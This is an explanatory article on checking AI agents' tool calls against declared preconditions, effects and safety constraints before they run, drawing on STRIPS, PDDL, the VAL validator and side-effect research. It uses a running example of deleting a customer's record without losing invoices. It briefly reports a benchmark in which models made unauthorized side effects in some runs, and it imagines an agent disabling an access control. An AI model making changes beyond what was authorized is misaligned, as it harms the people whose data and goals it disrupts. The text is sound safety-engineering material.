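# Declared preconditions and effects as a basis for checking agent actions before they run

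## What are declared preconditions and effects, and what are they meant to catch?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding sequences of actions to reach a goal. In planning, a precondition is a condition that must hold for an action to be permissible or to work as described, and an effect is a change that the action makes. Researchers have described actions this way since about 1970. A program can use these descriptions to work out how a plan would change the world without carrying it out.

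Preconditions and effects have a new use in software agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses what to do next and does it by calling tools, such as a database query, a payment service or an email account. Agents act quickly, and some of their actions can't be undone. If each tool had a declaration, meaning a machine-readable statement of its preconditions or effects, a separate program called a checker could compare the agent's plan with the declarations before the agent ran any of the plan.

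For example, a support assistant might have two tools. `archive_invoice(i)` copies invoice i to long-term storage, and `delete_customer(c)` deletes customer c's record and every invoice issued to that customer. The assistant's task is to remove the record of a customer named Ada, who has three invoices, of which only the first has been archived. The company also has a standing rule that the assistant must not lose an unarchived invoice. The obvious plan is a single call, `delete_customer(ada)`. This removes Ada's record but breaks the rule, because it permanently deletes the two unarchived invoices.

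### What a tool interface leaves out

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a new version on July 28, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. In the MCP specification, a tool definition has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema. It may also have a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations, which are hints about the tool's behavior. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers building on Claude, also uses a name, a description and an input schema. The schemas are written in JSON Schema, a notation for describing the structure of data. An input schema lists the tool's arguments, their types and which ones are required. In this form, `delete_customer` looks like this:

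```json
{
  "name": "delete_customer",
  "description": "Permanently deletes a customer record.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "ID of the customer to delete"
      }
    },
    "required": ["customer_id"]
  }
}
```

An agent can make a valid call from this definition, but the definition contains no condition on Ada's record and doesn't mention the invoices. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, make the general point that a schema covers how to call a tool, but not when the call is appropriate or what state it produces. The same gap appears when researchers score agents. *Prefix Executability* (2026) replays an agent's calls up to the first one that cannot run. A call counts as executable only if the tool is available, the arguments fit the schema, the preconditions hold in the current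 state, and any value carried over from an earlier step is present and of the right type. An ordinary schema is enough to check whether the arguments fit, but not whether the preconditions hold, because that depends on the state of the world at that moment, which a schema has no place for.

A fuller description could mention the invoices, and real documentation often includes similar details. *Delete a customer*, a reference page from the payments company Stripe, warns that the deletion is permanent and immediately cancels the customer's active subscriptions. An older edition of *Delete a customer* from Chargebee, which sells subscription billing software, describes a case very close to Ada's, in which the call irreversibly deletes the customer's subscriptions, invoices and transactions. Chargebee's current edition also lists preconditions under their own heading. For instance, the customer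 must not be part of an account hierarchy or have linked gift subscriptions. All of this is prose, which a language model can read and may well heed, but a checker can do little with it until somebody turns the sentences into conditions on the company's data.

An agent usually finds out when it has broken a precondition, because the call fails. In an example from the Model Context Protocol specification's chapter *Tools* (2026), a server rejects a departure date in the past and returns the reason, so that the model can correct the call and try again. This is a reasonable way to recover from a wrong date, but it doesn't protect Ada's invoices, because deleting the record succeeds and the agent receives a success message.

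### Actions as changes to a set of facts

Declaring preconditions and effects takes a vocabulary of facts. A fluent is a fact about the world that actions can make true or false, and a state is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment. Ada's case needs only a few. Let `on-file(x)` mean that the live database holds a record of x, `archived(i)` that the archive holds a copy of invoice i, and `issued-to(i, c)` that invoice i went to customer c. Before the assistant does anything, the state s is this set:

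```
on-file(ada)
on-file(inv1)         on-file(inv2)         on-file(inv3)
archived(inv1)
issued-to(inv1, ada)  issued-to(inv2, ada)  issued-to(inv3, ada)
```

Any fluent absent from the set counts as false, so the second and third invoices are unarchived.

An action model formally describes an action by what must hold before it and what it changes. The simplest standard form has three lists of fluents: Pre contains those that must be true beforehand, Add contains those the action makes true, and Del contains those it makes false.

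| | archive_invoice(inv2) | delete_customer(ada) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre | on-file(inv2) | on-file(ada) |
| Add | archived(inv2) | (empty) |
| Del | (empty) | on-file(ada), on-file(inv1), on-file(inv2), on-file(inv3) |

The lists are enough to compute what happens next. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, a paper from 2022, write δ(s, a) for the state that results from doing action a in state s, and give the usual rule:

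```
δ(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)    if Pre(a) ⊆ s
          undefined                otherwise
```

An action can go ahead if every fluent in Pre is in the current state. The predicted next state is the current state with everything in Del removed and then everything in Add put in. The only precondition for `delete_customer(ada)` is `on-file(ada)`, which is in s, so the action can go ahead. Removing the four fluents in Del leaves `archived(inv1)` and the three `issued-to` facts. In the predicted state, the second and third invoices are neither on file nor archived. A few set operations are enough to predict this loss while Ada's record is still in the database.

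If the assistant tried to delete Ada again, `on-file(ada)` would be missing and the next state would be undefined, which means only that the model makes no prediction. The real tool would still do something, and a good one would respond harmlessly. Stripe, for example, returns an error when the customer ID does not exist.

The order in which additions and deletions are applied matters only when the same fluent is on both lists. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) applies the additions first. For example, a tool that replaces a customer's address might be called by mistake with the address already in the record, which puts that address on both lists. The record keeps the address if the deletion comes first, but ends up with no address if the addition comes first. The people who write the declarations and the checker therefore have to agree on the order.

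### STRIPS and PDDL

The three lists come from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program for planning a robot's actions. In the technical note *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described each operator by its name and parameters, its preconditions and its effects, and split the effects into an add list and a delete list. The paper *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) was published the next year. In the original, preconditions were formulas of first-order logic, and a theorem prover decided whether they held. Researchers later simplified the language to true-or-false facts, as Aiello and Georgievski recount, and the rule above applies to that version.

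The 1970 note also distinguished operators from routines. An operator is a description that a planner applies to a model of the world, while a routine is the program that moves the robot. For a software agent, the tool is the routine and the declaration is the operator. Checking a plan in advance means applying the operators without running the routines, so the result is only as reliable as the operators' descriptions of the routines.

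In 1998, a committee chaired by Drew McDermott of Yale wrote PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, for a planning competition. Planners had used different notations until then, which made it hard to compare them on the same problems. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote in the language's manual, *PDDL*, that it was intended to express only the "physics" of a domain: what facts there are, what actions are possible and what those actions do. Leaving out advice about which action to choose suits a checker, which has no part in choosing the plan.

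PDDL can also express more than three fixed lists. The manual opens with a briefcase. Moving the briefcase from home to the office also moves everything inside it, and the sample problem is to get the briefcase and a dictionary to work while leaving a paycheck, which happens to be in the briefcase, at home. A planner that overlooked the contents would carry the paycheck to the office. Ada's invoices are in the same position as the paycheck, and the same construction describes them:

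```lisp
(:action delete_customer
   :parameters (?c - customer)
   :precondition (on-file ?c)
   :effect (and (not (on-file ?c))
                (forall (?i - invoice)
                   (when (issued-to ?i ?c)
                         (not (on-file ?i))))))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables. In PDDL, a deletion is written as a negated fact rather than in a separate delete list, so the first effect takes the customer off file. The second effect is universally quantified: every invoice issued to this customer before the call is off file afterward. The condition after `when` determines which invoices this effect changes. It is not a precondition, so a customer with no invoices can still be deleted, and the second effect then changes nothing.

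The Del list in the table names Ada's three invoices one by one, so it would be wrong if a fourth arrived. The quantified PDDL action would still be correct, and it works for every other customer too.

The standing rule does not appear in the action, and it should not. `delete_customer` works perfectly well on a customer with unarchived invoices; it is the company that objects. The company could ask for an extra precondition on the tool, much as Chargebee refuses to delete customers in an account hierarchy. But then every other tool that can remove an invoice would need the same precondition, and somebody would forget one. The 1998 version of PDDL allows a rule to stand on its own, as a safety constraint:

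```lisp
(:safety
   (forall (?i - invoice)
      (or (on-file ?i) (archived ?i))))
```

A safety constraint might require every invoice to be on file or in the archive. The example in the PDDL manual is nearly the same rule, meant to keep a software robot from deleting files that have no backup on tape. There seems to have been little demand for the feature at the time. *PDDL papers*, a list kept by ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, records that the organizers of the 2000 competition left out safety constraints and other features that the first competition had not used.

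Researchers have begun to apply this vocabulary to agents. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (Ji, 2026) models agent harnesses, the programs that offer tools to a language model and carry out its calls. Because harnesses can load and unload tools during a run, Ji treats loading a tool as an action that changes the state, the available actions and their effects. For Ada's assistant, a check made in the morning may no longer hold in the afternoon if its tools have changed.

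### Side effects

With declarations like these, a checker can catch a call made at the wrong time, such as archiving an invoice that is no longer on file. It can also catch a call that is made at a good time and succeeds but changes too much. The second mistake is harder to notice otherwise because it produces no error message.

A side effect is a change that a plan makes but that is not part of its goal. This follows the informal definition in Klassen and colleagues, who attribute side effects to incomplete goals, since people who set a task say what they want changed but seldom list what they want kept. Their example, taken from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that breaks a vase because nobody told it not to. Ada's case likewise has an incomplete goal, which is only that her record be off file, and the one-call plan has three side effects, one for each invoice.

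Some side effects are worse than others. The first invoice has a copy in the archive, so removing it from the live database is harmless. Removing the other two breaks the company's rule and is unwanted. A side effect can even be useful. If the assistant archived the second invoice before deleting anything, that would also be a change outside the goal, but it would protect the invoice. A checker that rejected every side effect would block this step. Formal measures exist for counting and weighing side effects, but the lists and the transition rule do not by themselves distinguish good side effects from bad ones. That depends on whose interests are at stake. The accounts department needs the other two invoices, while Ada might be glad to have them deleted.

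The same paper points out another limit, which applies to planning in general. People have usually written planning domains by hand for a particular task, often without the symbols needed to represent many side effects. The example has no fluent for subscriptions, so if `delete_customer` also cancelled Ada's subscription, as Stripe's version does, the computed state would not show the cancellation.

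### Three old difficulties

Planning researchers have long known three reasons an action model can go wrong, and all three apply to deleting Ada's record. The frame problem is how to state that the deletion leaves everything else unchanged, including every other customer and invoice, without writing a line for each. The ramification problem is how to account for indirect effects, such as when the tool's code deletes one row in the customer table and the database then removes the invoices that depended on it. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions the deletion depends on. For example, Ada must be on file, but the database must also be running, the assistant's password must be valid, and no other program may have locked the record.

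The PDDL action above avoids the ramification problem only because its author knew about the invoices and included them. It handles the frame problem with a convention that Nilsson and Fikes adopted in 1970 and Ghallab and colleagues kept, which is to state what changes and assume that everything else stays the same. The qualification problem remains, because the action lists only one precondition and certainly needs more.

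Even with complete and accurate declarations, the checker takes the goal and the standing rules as given. A plan that archived both invoices and deleted Ada's record would pass even if the request came from someone posing as Ada, or if tax law required the company to keep the record for another five years and nobody had written that down as a rule. Whoever sets the task or approves the call has to decide whether the record should be deleted at all.

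## How does a checker test a plan against the declarations?

A checker takes the current state, the plan, the declarations of the tools in the plan, the goal and any standing rules. It then simulates the plan one action at a time, using the transition rule from planning:

```
check(s, plan, goal, rules):
    for each action a in plan, in order:
        if some fluent in Pre(a) is not in s:
            stop and report a and the missing fluents
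        s := (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)
        if s breaks a rule:
            stop and report a, the rule and the objects involved
    if the goal does not hold in s:
        report the goal
    otherwise, pass the plan
```

Ada's one-call plan passes the precondition test. The checker then looks up which invoices went to Ada and turns the quantified effect of `delete_customer` into three specific deletions. The resulting state breaks the company's rule, so the checker stops and reports that step 1 would lose the second and third invoices.

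A checker has to stop at a failed precondition because the model doesn't define the state that would follow. The next state is still well defined after a broken rule, so a checker could continue and collect further violations, which would give the agent more information for rewriting the plan.

### Plan validators

Planning researchers call such a program a plan validator. The best known is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox first developed for the 2002 international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). They call a plan executable if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and valid if it also ends in a state that satisfies the goal. By this standard Ada's one-call plan is valid, because the goal requires only that the record be off file. The checker can flag the plan only because it also receives the company's rule as input.

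In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed, and a more verbose mode names the failed actions. Howey and colleagues found that this was often too little. A factory machine might have a complicated precondition for starting, and fail to start only because nobody had switched it on. They therefore added repair advice, which VAL derives from the structure of the unsatisfied condition. If "and" joins the parts of the condition, the advice lists every false part and the planner has to fix them all, whereas if "or" joins them, fixing one is enough. For the company's rule, the advice would be to make either `on-file(inv2)` or `archived(inv2)` true, and likewise for the third invoice.

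The advice identifies the condition that has to become true, but not which action would achieve it. According to Howey and colleagues, choosing that action can be as hard as planning from scratch in the worst case. But the repair is obvious when only one action could achieve the condition, as in Ada's case, where `archive_invoice` is the assistant's only way to archive anything.

VAL was also used in work on operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander. People wrote the plans, partly because no planning language could express all their goals, some of which were political or ambiguous. VAL checked the parts that could be modelled, such as whether the battery's charge would fall below a critical level, and the planners revised their plans and resubmitted them. A language model agent could replace the human planners in this loop, since the check doesn't depend on who wrote the plan or how.

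A validator can contain mistakes too. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) warn that VAL's many speed optimizations make it hard to see whether its code follows the intended meaning of PDDL. The basic loop above is short enough for a person to read in full, which may matter more than speed when the checker is screening irreversible actions.

### Why checking is easier than planning

A checker visits only the states that the plan passes through, and each step takes a few set operations. Nebel and Bäckström (1994) note in *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation* that a program can compute the result of a given sequence of actions in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

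Finding a plan involves searching through possible states, and n fluents allow 2ⁿ of them. Ada's example has ten fluents, counting those that are false at the start, so it has 1,024 possible states. With 300 fluents, there are more possible states than atoms in the observable universe. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. A program can solve such a problem with polynomial memory, but every known general method can take exponential time. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, recall that the result holds even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. They add that a program can verify a plan in polynomial time if the plan has polynomial length. Some planning problems have only exponentially long solutions,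 but an agent's plan of a few dozen calls is short enough to verify quickly.

Checking gets harder when the plan leaves the order of its actions open. Suppose the assistant issued three calls at once, two to archive invoices and one to delete Ada's record. The calls could take effect in any of six orders, and only the two that end with the deletion are safe. Ten simultaneous calls have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Nebel and Bäckström show that a program can still check the preconditions and the goal for all orders in polynomial time if no action has conditional effects. With conditional effects, they found no polynomial-time method that works in general. The simplest remedy is for the checker to require a fixed order for any calls that involve the same records.

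### Two kinds of constraint

Ten years before the VAL paper, Weld and Etzioni asked in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994) how to stop a plan from doing harm while achieving its goal. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. In their main example, a user tells a software robot, or softbot, to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files that nobody had backed up to tape.

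They considered giving the agent a utility function, which scores every state of the world. The agent would then have to look for the best plan rather than an acceptable one, and might have to examine every possible plan. Asking the agent to prove in a general logic of time that each action was harmless would also take too much computation. A third option was to engineer safe reactions by hand, but a programmer would have to redo the work for every goal and for every user with a different idea of harm. They chose two simple constraints that an ordinary planner could enforce.

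The constraint `dont-disturb(C)` forbids the agent to make condition C false at any point. `restore(C)` is weaker, and allows the agent to make C false for a while if C is true again when the plan ends. For example, an agent searching old mail might have to decompress some files, and `restore(compressed(f))` requires it to compress them again afterward. Let W₀ describe the initial state, Wⱼ the state after the j-th of n actions, and G the goal. The symbol ⊨ means that what stands on its left makes the formula on its right true, and θ replaces the variables in C with particular objects. The definitions are then:

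```
dont-disturb(C):   for every step j from 1 to n and every θ,
                   if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

restore(C):        for every θ,
                   if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ
```

Both definitions protect only what was true in the initial state. If somebody lost an invoice years ago, the assistant can still delete customers, because it isn't responsible for the old loss. It can also create a temporary file and then delete it, since the file did not exist at the start. `dont-disturb` constraints can never contradict one another, because a plan that does nothing satisfies them all. With constraints that instead require a condition to hold over some period, no program can decide in every case whether a set of them is consistent.

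Weld and Etzioni rank `dont-disturb` above the user's order and `restore` below it. They reserve `dont-disturb` for changes so hazardous that the agent should never cause them. If the only way to free disk space is to delete valuable files, the agent should refuse. `restore` covers tidiness, which matters less, so if the only way to carry out an order would leave one file decompressed, the agent should still carry it out. The ranking makes sense when the loss would be permanent, because a user can repeat a refused order but can't recover a lost file. It is also rigid, since a `dont-disturb` constraint on something trivial would block even an urgent request. Weld and Etzioni list trade-offs among their open questions.

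### The violation test and the four repairs

The checking loop tests complete states. Weld and Etzioni used a planner that builds a plan piece by piece, often before it knows the complete state at each point, so they needed a test for single effects. Their function `violation(E, C)` returns the condition under which effect E would make C false. For example, if E makes P false and C is "P or Q", the violation condition is that Q is false too. The function returns False if E can never make C false, and True if E always does.

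One call takes O(ec) time, where e is the number of facts the action changes and c is the number of facts in the constraint when written as an "and" of "ors". Deleting Ada changes four facts and the invoice rule contains two, so the test needs about eight comparisons.

If the result is anything other than False, the planner has four options:

| Repair | When it is possible | What the planner does |
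|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true in the initial state | Adds the action unchanged |
| Confront | The effect happens only under some condition S | Adds the action, with a new subgoal that S be false when it runs |
| Evade | Other actions can make the violation condition false | Adds the action, with a new subgoal that keeps the violation condition false afterward |
| Refuse | Always | Leaves the action out and looks for another way |

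In the disk example, the constraint requires every file to exist or be on tape, and a proposed command would delete `paper.tex`. The violation condition is that `paper.tex` is not on tape. The planner can't disavow the effect, because the file exists in the initial state, and it can't confront it, because the deletion is unconditional. It must either evade by archiving the file first or refuse.

Disavowal, as Weld and Etzioni word it, is too lenient for rules that contain an "or". Suppose an invoice starts out archived but not on file. A plan copies it back to the live database, purges the archive copy and then deletes the live one. The last step only returns `on-file` to its initial value, so the planner could disavow it, even though it removes the only remaining copy. The checking loop would catch this, because it tests the rule in the full state after every action.

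For `restore`, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds cleanup goals for whatever the plan has disturbed. Cleaning up can make a new mess, as when wiping a countertop drops crumbs on the floor, so the planner tests the cleanup actions too. If it can't achieve a cleanup goal, it drops that goal. This gives the user's order priority in cases the formal definition doesn't cover, since its exception applies only to goals that directly contradict the constraint. The planner can also miss a tidy plan, because it doesn't go back if it chose the messier of two workable actions in the first phase. Weld and Etzioni had not run into this problem in the cases they tried, and they point out that most actions in software and kitchens are easy to reverse.

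### Ada's plan, repaired

The company's rule can be written as `dont-disturb(on-file(i) ∨ archived(i))`, where ∨ means "or" and i stands for any invoice. If i could also stand for a customer, the rule would protect Ada's own record, which is on file and not archived, and no plan could achieve the goal.

At the start, the rule's condition is true of all three invoices. `delete_customer(ada)` makes `on-file(i)` false for each, so the violation condition is that `archived(i)` is false. This is true of the second and third invoices, so the checker flags both.

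Disavowal is impossible because both invoices are on file in the initial state. Confrontation is possible in principle, because the deletion affects only invoices issued to Ada. If the assistant had a tool for reassigning invoices, it could move them to another customer and then delete Ada without breaking this rule. The invoices would then be attributed to the wrong customer, but no rule forbids that. The assistant has no such tool, so it can't use confrontation here.

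That leaves evasion. Both invoices must be in the archive after the deletion. Deleting a customer doesn't touch the archive, so it is enough for them to be there beforehand. Two calls to `archive_invoice` achieve this, and the one-step plan becomes a three-step plan:

| Step | Precondition | Predicted change | Invoices lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `archive_invoice(inv2)` | `on-file(inv2)` holds | `archived(inv2)` becomes true | none |
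| `archive_invoice(inv3)` | `on-file(inv3)` holds | `archived(inv3)` becomes true | none |
| `delete_customer(ada)` | `on-file(ada)` holds | Ada and her three invoices go off file | none |

The final state satisfies the goal, so the plan passes. The order of the steps matters. If the assistant planned to delete Ada first and archive the invoices afterward, the checker would reject the plan at step 1 because of the rule. Even if the rule were weakened to `restore`, the plan would fail at step 2, because the precondition of `archive_invoice(inv2)` requires the invoice to still be on file.

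If the archive were out of service, the assistant would have to refuse the request, or at least hand it back to a person, and Ada's record would stay where it was.

### What the check assumes

All this works because the example gives the checker everything it needs. Weld and Etzioni explicitly assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that only the agent causes change, and that each action is indivisible and has entirely predictable effects.

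Each assumption can fail for Ada's assistant. The archive's index might list the first invoice although the stored copy is corrupt, and the checker would then count a lost invoice as safe. A colleague might issue Ada a fourth invoice between the check and the deletion, and the real tool would delete that invoice too, although the plan had passed. Checking again right before the call would narrow this gap, and locking Ada's records from the check until the deletion would close it. An action might also stop halfway, for instance if the connection drops after `archive_invoice` creates an empty file.

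Weld and Etzioni also require each action description to list every fact that the action changes. They do not allow general rules from which a program could work out the indirect changes. This avoids the ramification problem by leaving that work to whoever writes the descriptions, which they call unpalatable but standard in planning. They conclude that the most important open question is how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

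Weld and Etzioni were also unsure how well the two constraints capture harm. Some tasks legitimately use things up, and an agent required to use as little as possible might have to compare every plan. Preventing people from harming themselves is even harder. A prompt asking whether a user really wants to delete all their files is a primitive version of this, and Weld and Etzioni guessed that users would find anything more ambitious extremely annoying.

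### Later ways to write the rules

Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, added a richer set of constraints to PDDL for the fifth planning competition. These apply to the whole sequence of states that a plan produces. With `always`, the company's rule looks like this:

```lisp
(:constraints
   (always (forall (?i - invoice)
              (or (on-file ?i) (archived ?i)))))
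```

Other operators cover timing. For example, `(sometime-before (not (on-file ada)) (approved ada))` requires any state in which Ada is off file to come after a state in which someone has approved the deletion. Authors can put such constraints in the same file as the action models, and Gerevini and Long suggest doing so for legal requirements and operating procedures that every plan must respect. The constraints can mention only states, not actions, so a rule against emailing a customer twice would need a fluent that records the first email. PDDL3 also has preferences, which a plan may break for a penalty that the author sets, but someone has to state each preference first.

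A simpler form is the avoid condition, a formula that must stay false throughout the plan. For the company, the condition would be that some invoice is neither on file nor archived. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies how planners can best handle such formulas. Like `always` but unlike `dont-disturb`, an avoid condition also applies to the initial state. If an old invoice were already missing, every plan would fail, including plans unrelated to invoices. This makes `dont-disturb` more practical for a live database, where some records are bound to be wrong already.

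Steinmetz and colleagues also compared ways of enforcing the rule. When the rule was added to the preconditions of every action, a planner given 30 minutes per task solved 43 of 573 solvable tasks. The same planner solved 271 when it kept the rule separate and discarded any state that broke it. Much of the difference came from rewriting a long formula for every action. This would slow a checker testing a single plan much less, but testing the rule once per state is still the simpler design.

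Their other methods predict when a planner can no longer reach the goal without breaking the rule. On 290 tasks with no acceptable plan, discarding bad states proved that none existed for 83, while the best prediction method proved it for 139. Such predictions could help with agents that choose each call only after seeing the result of the last. Suppose the assistant began by permanently closing Ada's archive folder, so that nothing more could be added. This call breaks no rule, but afterwards every way of deleting Ada loses two invoices. A checker with the whole plan would find the problem by simulating the later steps, but one that saw only one call at a time would let the folder close and then have to refuse the deletion.

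## How can a checker tell unwanted changes from wanted ones?

The checker caught the loss of Ada's invoices because the company had a rule about it. Weld and Etzioni's `dont-disturb` and `restore` also protect only the conditions somebody has named. But nobody writes a rule for everything they would mind losing, and agents make changes that nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that achieved their goal. Ambiguous requests were the riskiest, but the rate still averaged 8.4% on unambiguous tasks that contained a structural trap.

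The benchmark could count these changes because it stated explicitly what the user had authorized. An ordinary office has no such written record. Suppose Ada's company never wrote down its rule about invoices, and the checker has only the declarations, the plan and the goal.

### Counting changes

Klassen and colleagues start from a cautious position: an agent that knows nothing better should leave the world as close as possible to how it found it. The simplest way to measure closeness is to count fluents. Let s₀ be the state before the plan, sₙ the state after it and G the set of fluents that the goal asks for. A fluent side effect is then either of these:

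```
f became true:    f ∉ s₀,  f ∈ sₙ  and  f ∉ G
f became false:   f ∈ s₀  and  f ∉ sₙ
```

A plan is fluent-preserving if no other plan for the same goal has fewer fluent side effects. In this definition, goals contain only fluents to make true. Ada's goal includes a fluent to make false, so it makes sense not to count that change as a side effect either.

In Ada's case, a checker that chose the plan with fewer side effects would pick the one-call plan, which destroys the invoices. That plan has three side effects, because it takes three invoices off file. The repaired plan archives the second and third invoices first, so it has five side effects, the same three plus two new archive copies.

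Klassen and colleagues suggest giving some fluents more weight than others, such as whether a vase is broken. Weighting doesn't help here, because the repaired plan makes every change that the one-call plan makes, and two more, so it scores worse under any positive weights on single changes. The measure would need an extra penalty for the combination "neither on file nor archived", and anyone who knew to add that penalty could have written the rule instead.

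Counting also misses changes that a plan makes and then reverses. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, give the example of someone who leaves the front door open while out buying groceries and locks it on returning. The final state looks fine, although the house was open to anyone for an hour. They propose measuring the distance from the initial state after every step and summing these distances, so that a long disturbance adds more to the total than a short one. A software agent might similarly switch off an access control to do its work and switch it on again at the end.

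They also distinguish necessary side effects, which occur in every plan that achieves the goal, from discretionary ones. Losing Ada's live invoices is a necessary side effect, since `delete_customer` is the only way to remove her and always deletes her invoices too. If the checker reported this loss at every deletion, people would soon stop reading its reports. Reporting only discretionary side effects would be more useful, but the program would have to prove that no plan could achieve the goal without the side effects it leaves out.

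### Other people's goals and plans

A change can suit one person and harm another, so Klassen and colleagues also judge a plan by what other agents can still do afterward.

A plan has a goal side effect on an agent if the agent could have achieved some goal before the plan ran but cannot achieve it afterward. To score plans, someone must supply a list of agents and their possible goals, with a weight for each. The score is the total weight of the goals that the plan makes impossible to achieve.

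Klassen and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world of Canadian wildlife. A robot truck has to drive to a factory, and it leaves oil on every cell it touches. A beaver and a raccoon live on the same grid and can't enter oily cells. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil cuts the animals off from all three places, causing three goal side effects. The truck can clean up to three cells on its way, but keeping every goal reachable would require cleaning four, so even the best plan causes one goal side effect.

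The truck can reach that score, with the same number of lost goals, in more than one way. It can clean cells so that the beaver can get to both the tree and the wood, but the raccoon stays stuck. Or it can let the beaver get to the tree and the raccoon to the fountain, although the raccoon's original plan no longer works and it has to take a different route.

Policy side effects capture this difference. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and a plan has a policy side effect if, after the plan runs, a policy that would have reached its goal no longer does. Helping only the beaver breaks one of the animals' three planned routes, while helping both animals breaks two. A plan that makes a goal unreachable breaks every policy for reaching it, but a plan can also break one policy and leave the goal reachable by another.

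To apply these measures to Ada, suppose a clerk in accounts may need to print any of her three invoices. The clerk normally opens the live copy but could also fetch an archived copy.

| | Delete Ada at once | Archive two invoices, then delete Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Fluents changed | 3 | 5 |
| Clerk's goals made unreachable | 2 | 0 |
| Clerk's usual routines broken | 3 | 3 |

Only the goal measure favors the better plan. It protects the invoices without a rule about them, because somebody listed what the clerk might want to do. The broken routines don't distinguish the plans, since every way of deleting Ada removes the live copies, but they are a reason to tell the clerk to look in the archive from now on.

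A list of likely goals may be easier to get than a complete set of rules. Klassen and McIlraith point out that many goals recur, so a library, for instance, can expect visitors to want to check out books. A company could draw its list from what its staff did with customer records last year. If each weight is the probability that a particular agent and goal will come next, the plan with the lowest score is the one most likely to leave the next agent able to achieve its goal.

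The test has to use the clerk's own abilities. Klassen and colleagues note that a tall robot can still reach an object it puts on a high shelf, but shorter agents can't. Similarly, the assistant might be able to restore an invoice from a backup that the clerk has no permission to open.

Goals missing from the list get no protection, and Klassen and colleagues warn that an agent may disrupt them further while preserving the listed ones. If Ada wants the company to erase all her data and nobody has listed that goal, archiving her invoices looks harmless. Their measures also consider only what somebody might do immediately after the plan. They don't cover a sequence of later goals, or people working at the same time as the agent.

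### What it takes to find a better plan

To find plans that do well on these measures, Klassen and colleagues rewrote each planning problem so that an existing cost-minimizing planner could solve it. When the measure is the number of changes, the planner must reach the goal and then take a checking action for each fluent outside the goal. That action adds 0 to the plan's cost if the fluent has its original value and 1 if it doesn't, so the plan with the lowest cost is the one with the fewest changes.

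Protecting goals is more complicated. After reaching the original goal, the planner saves a copy of the state. It then acts as each of the other agents in turn, tries to achieve that agent's goal, and returns to the saved copy before the next attempt. It incurs a penalty for every goal it gives up on.

They tested the wildlife problem and adapted versions of three domains from planning competitions. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, explain who gets in whose way: the agents are hoists in a storage domain, aircraft in a travel domain, and robots that paint floor tiles in a domain called floortile. A planner called LM-Cut solved most versions. The goal-preserving ones had conditional effects, which required another planner, LAMA. These are five of the twelve problems, with planning times in seconds:

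| Problem | Goals lost: ordinary plan | Goals lost: fewest changes | Goals lost: goal-preserving | Time: ordinary plan | Time: fewest changes | Time: goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 20.2 | 38.0 |
| floortile-a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 16.9 | 56.4 |
| floortile-c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 97.2 |
| storage-c | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 16.2 |
| storage-c3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 163.5 | 53.7 |

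In the wildlife problem, minimizing changes reduced the number of changed fluents from 17 to 13 but restored no goals for either animal. In floortile-a, it reduced the number of changes from six to two, but the new plan blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. No robot can stand on a painted tile, so one change in the wrong place can matter more than several elsewhere. Minimizing changes did avoid every goal side effect in floortile-c and the storage problems shown here.

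Klassen and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and are reluctant to generalize from it because so much depends on the domain. In seven of the twelve problems, the ordinary plan blocked no goals, so goal preservation could not improve on it. The wildlife result is the clearest evidence for goal preservation, which kept two of the three goals that the ordinary plan blocked but increased planning time from half a second to about 38 seconds.

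The storage-c3 problem is storage-c with two irrelevant duplicates of every object except the agents. The ordinary planner took 0.4 seconds on both. Finding the plan with the fewest changes went from about 8 seconds to 213, and finding a goal-preserving plan went from 17 seconds to 102, including the time to rewrite the problem. Much of this increase comes from a simple implementation that writes out every action for every combination of objects before it starts. Klassen and colleagues expect that a better one could avoid some of the extra time. Almost all the objects in a customer database are irrelevant to Ada, so a practical version would have to select the relevant records first.

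### What each measure costs a checker

Those times are for finding a plan. A checker already has a plan and only needs to score it, which takes much less computation for two of the three measures.

After its simulation, the checker can count changes by comparing the initial state with the predicted final state in one pass through the fluents. To judge a plan by that count, it needs either a limit that somebody has set or a second plan to compare.

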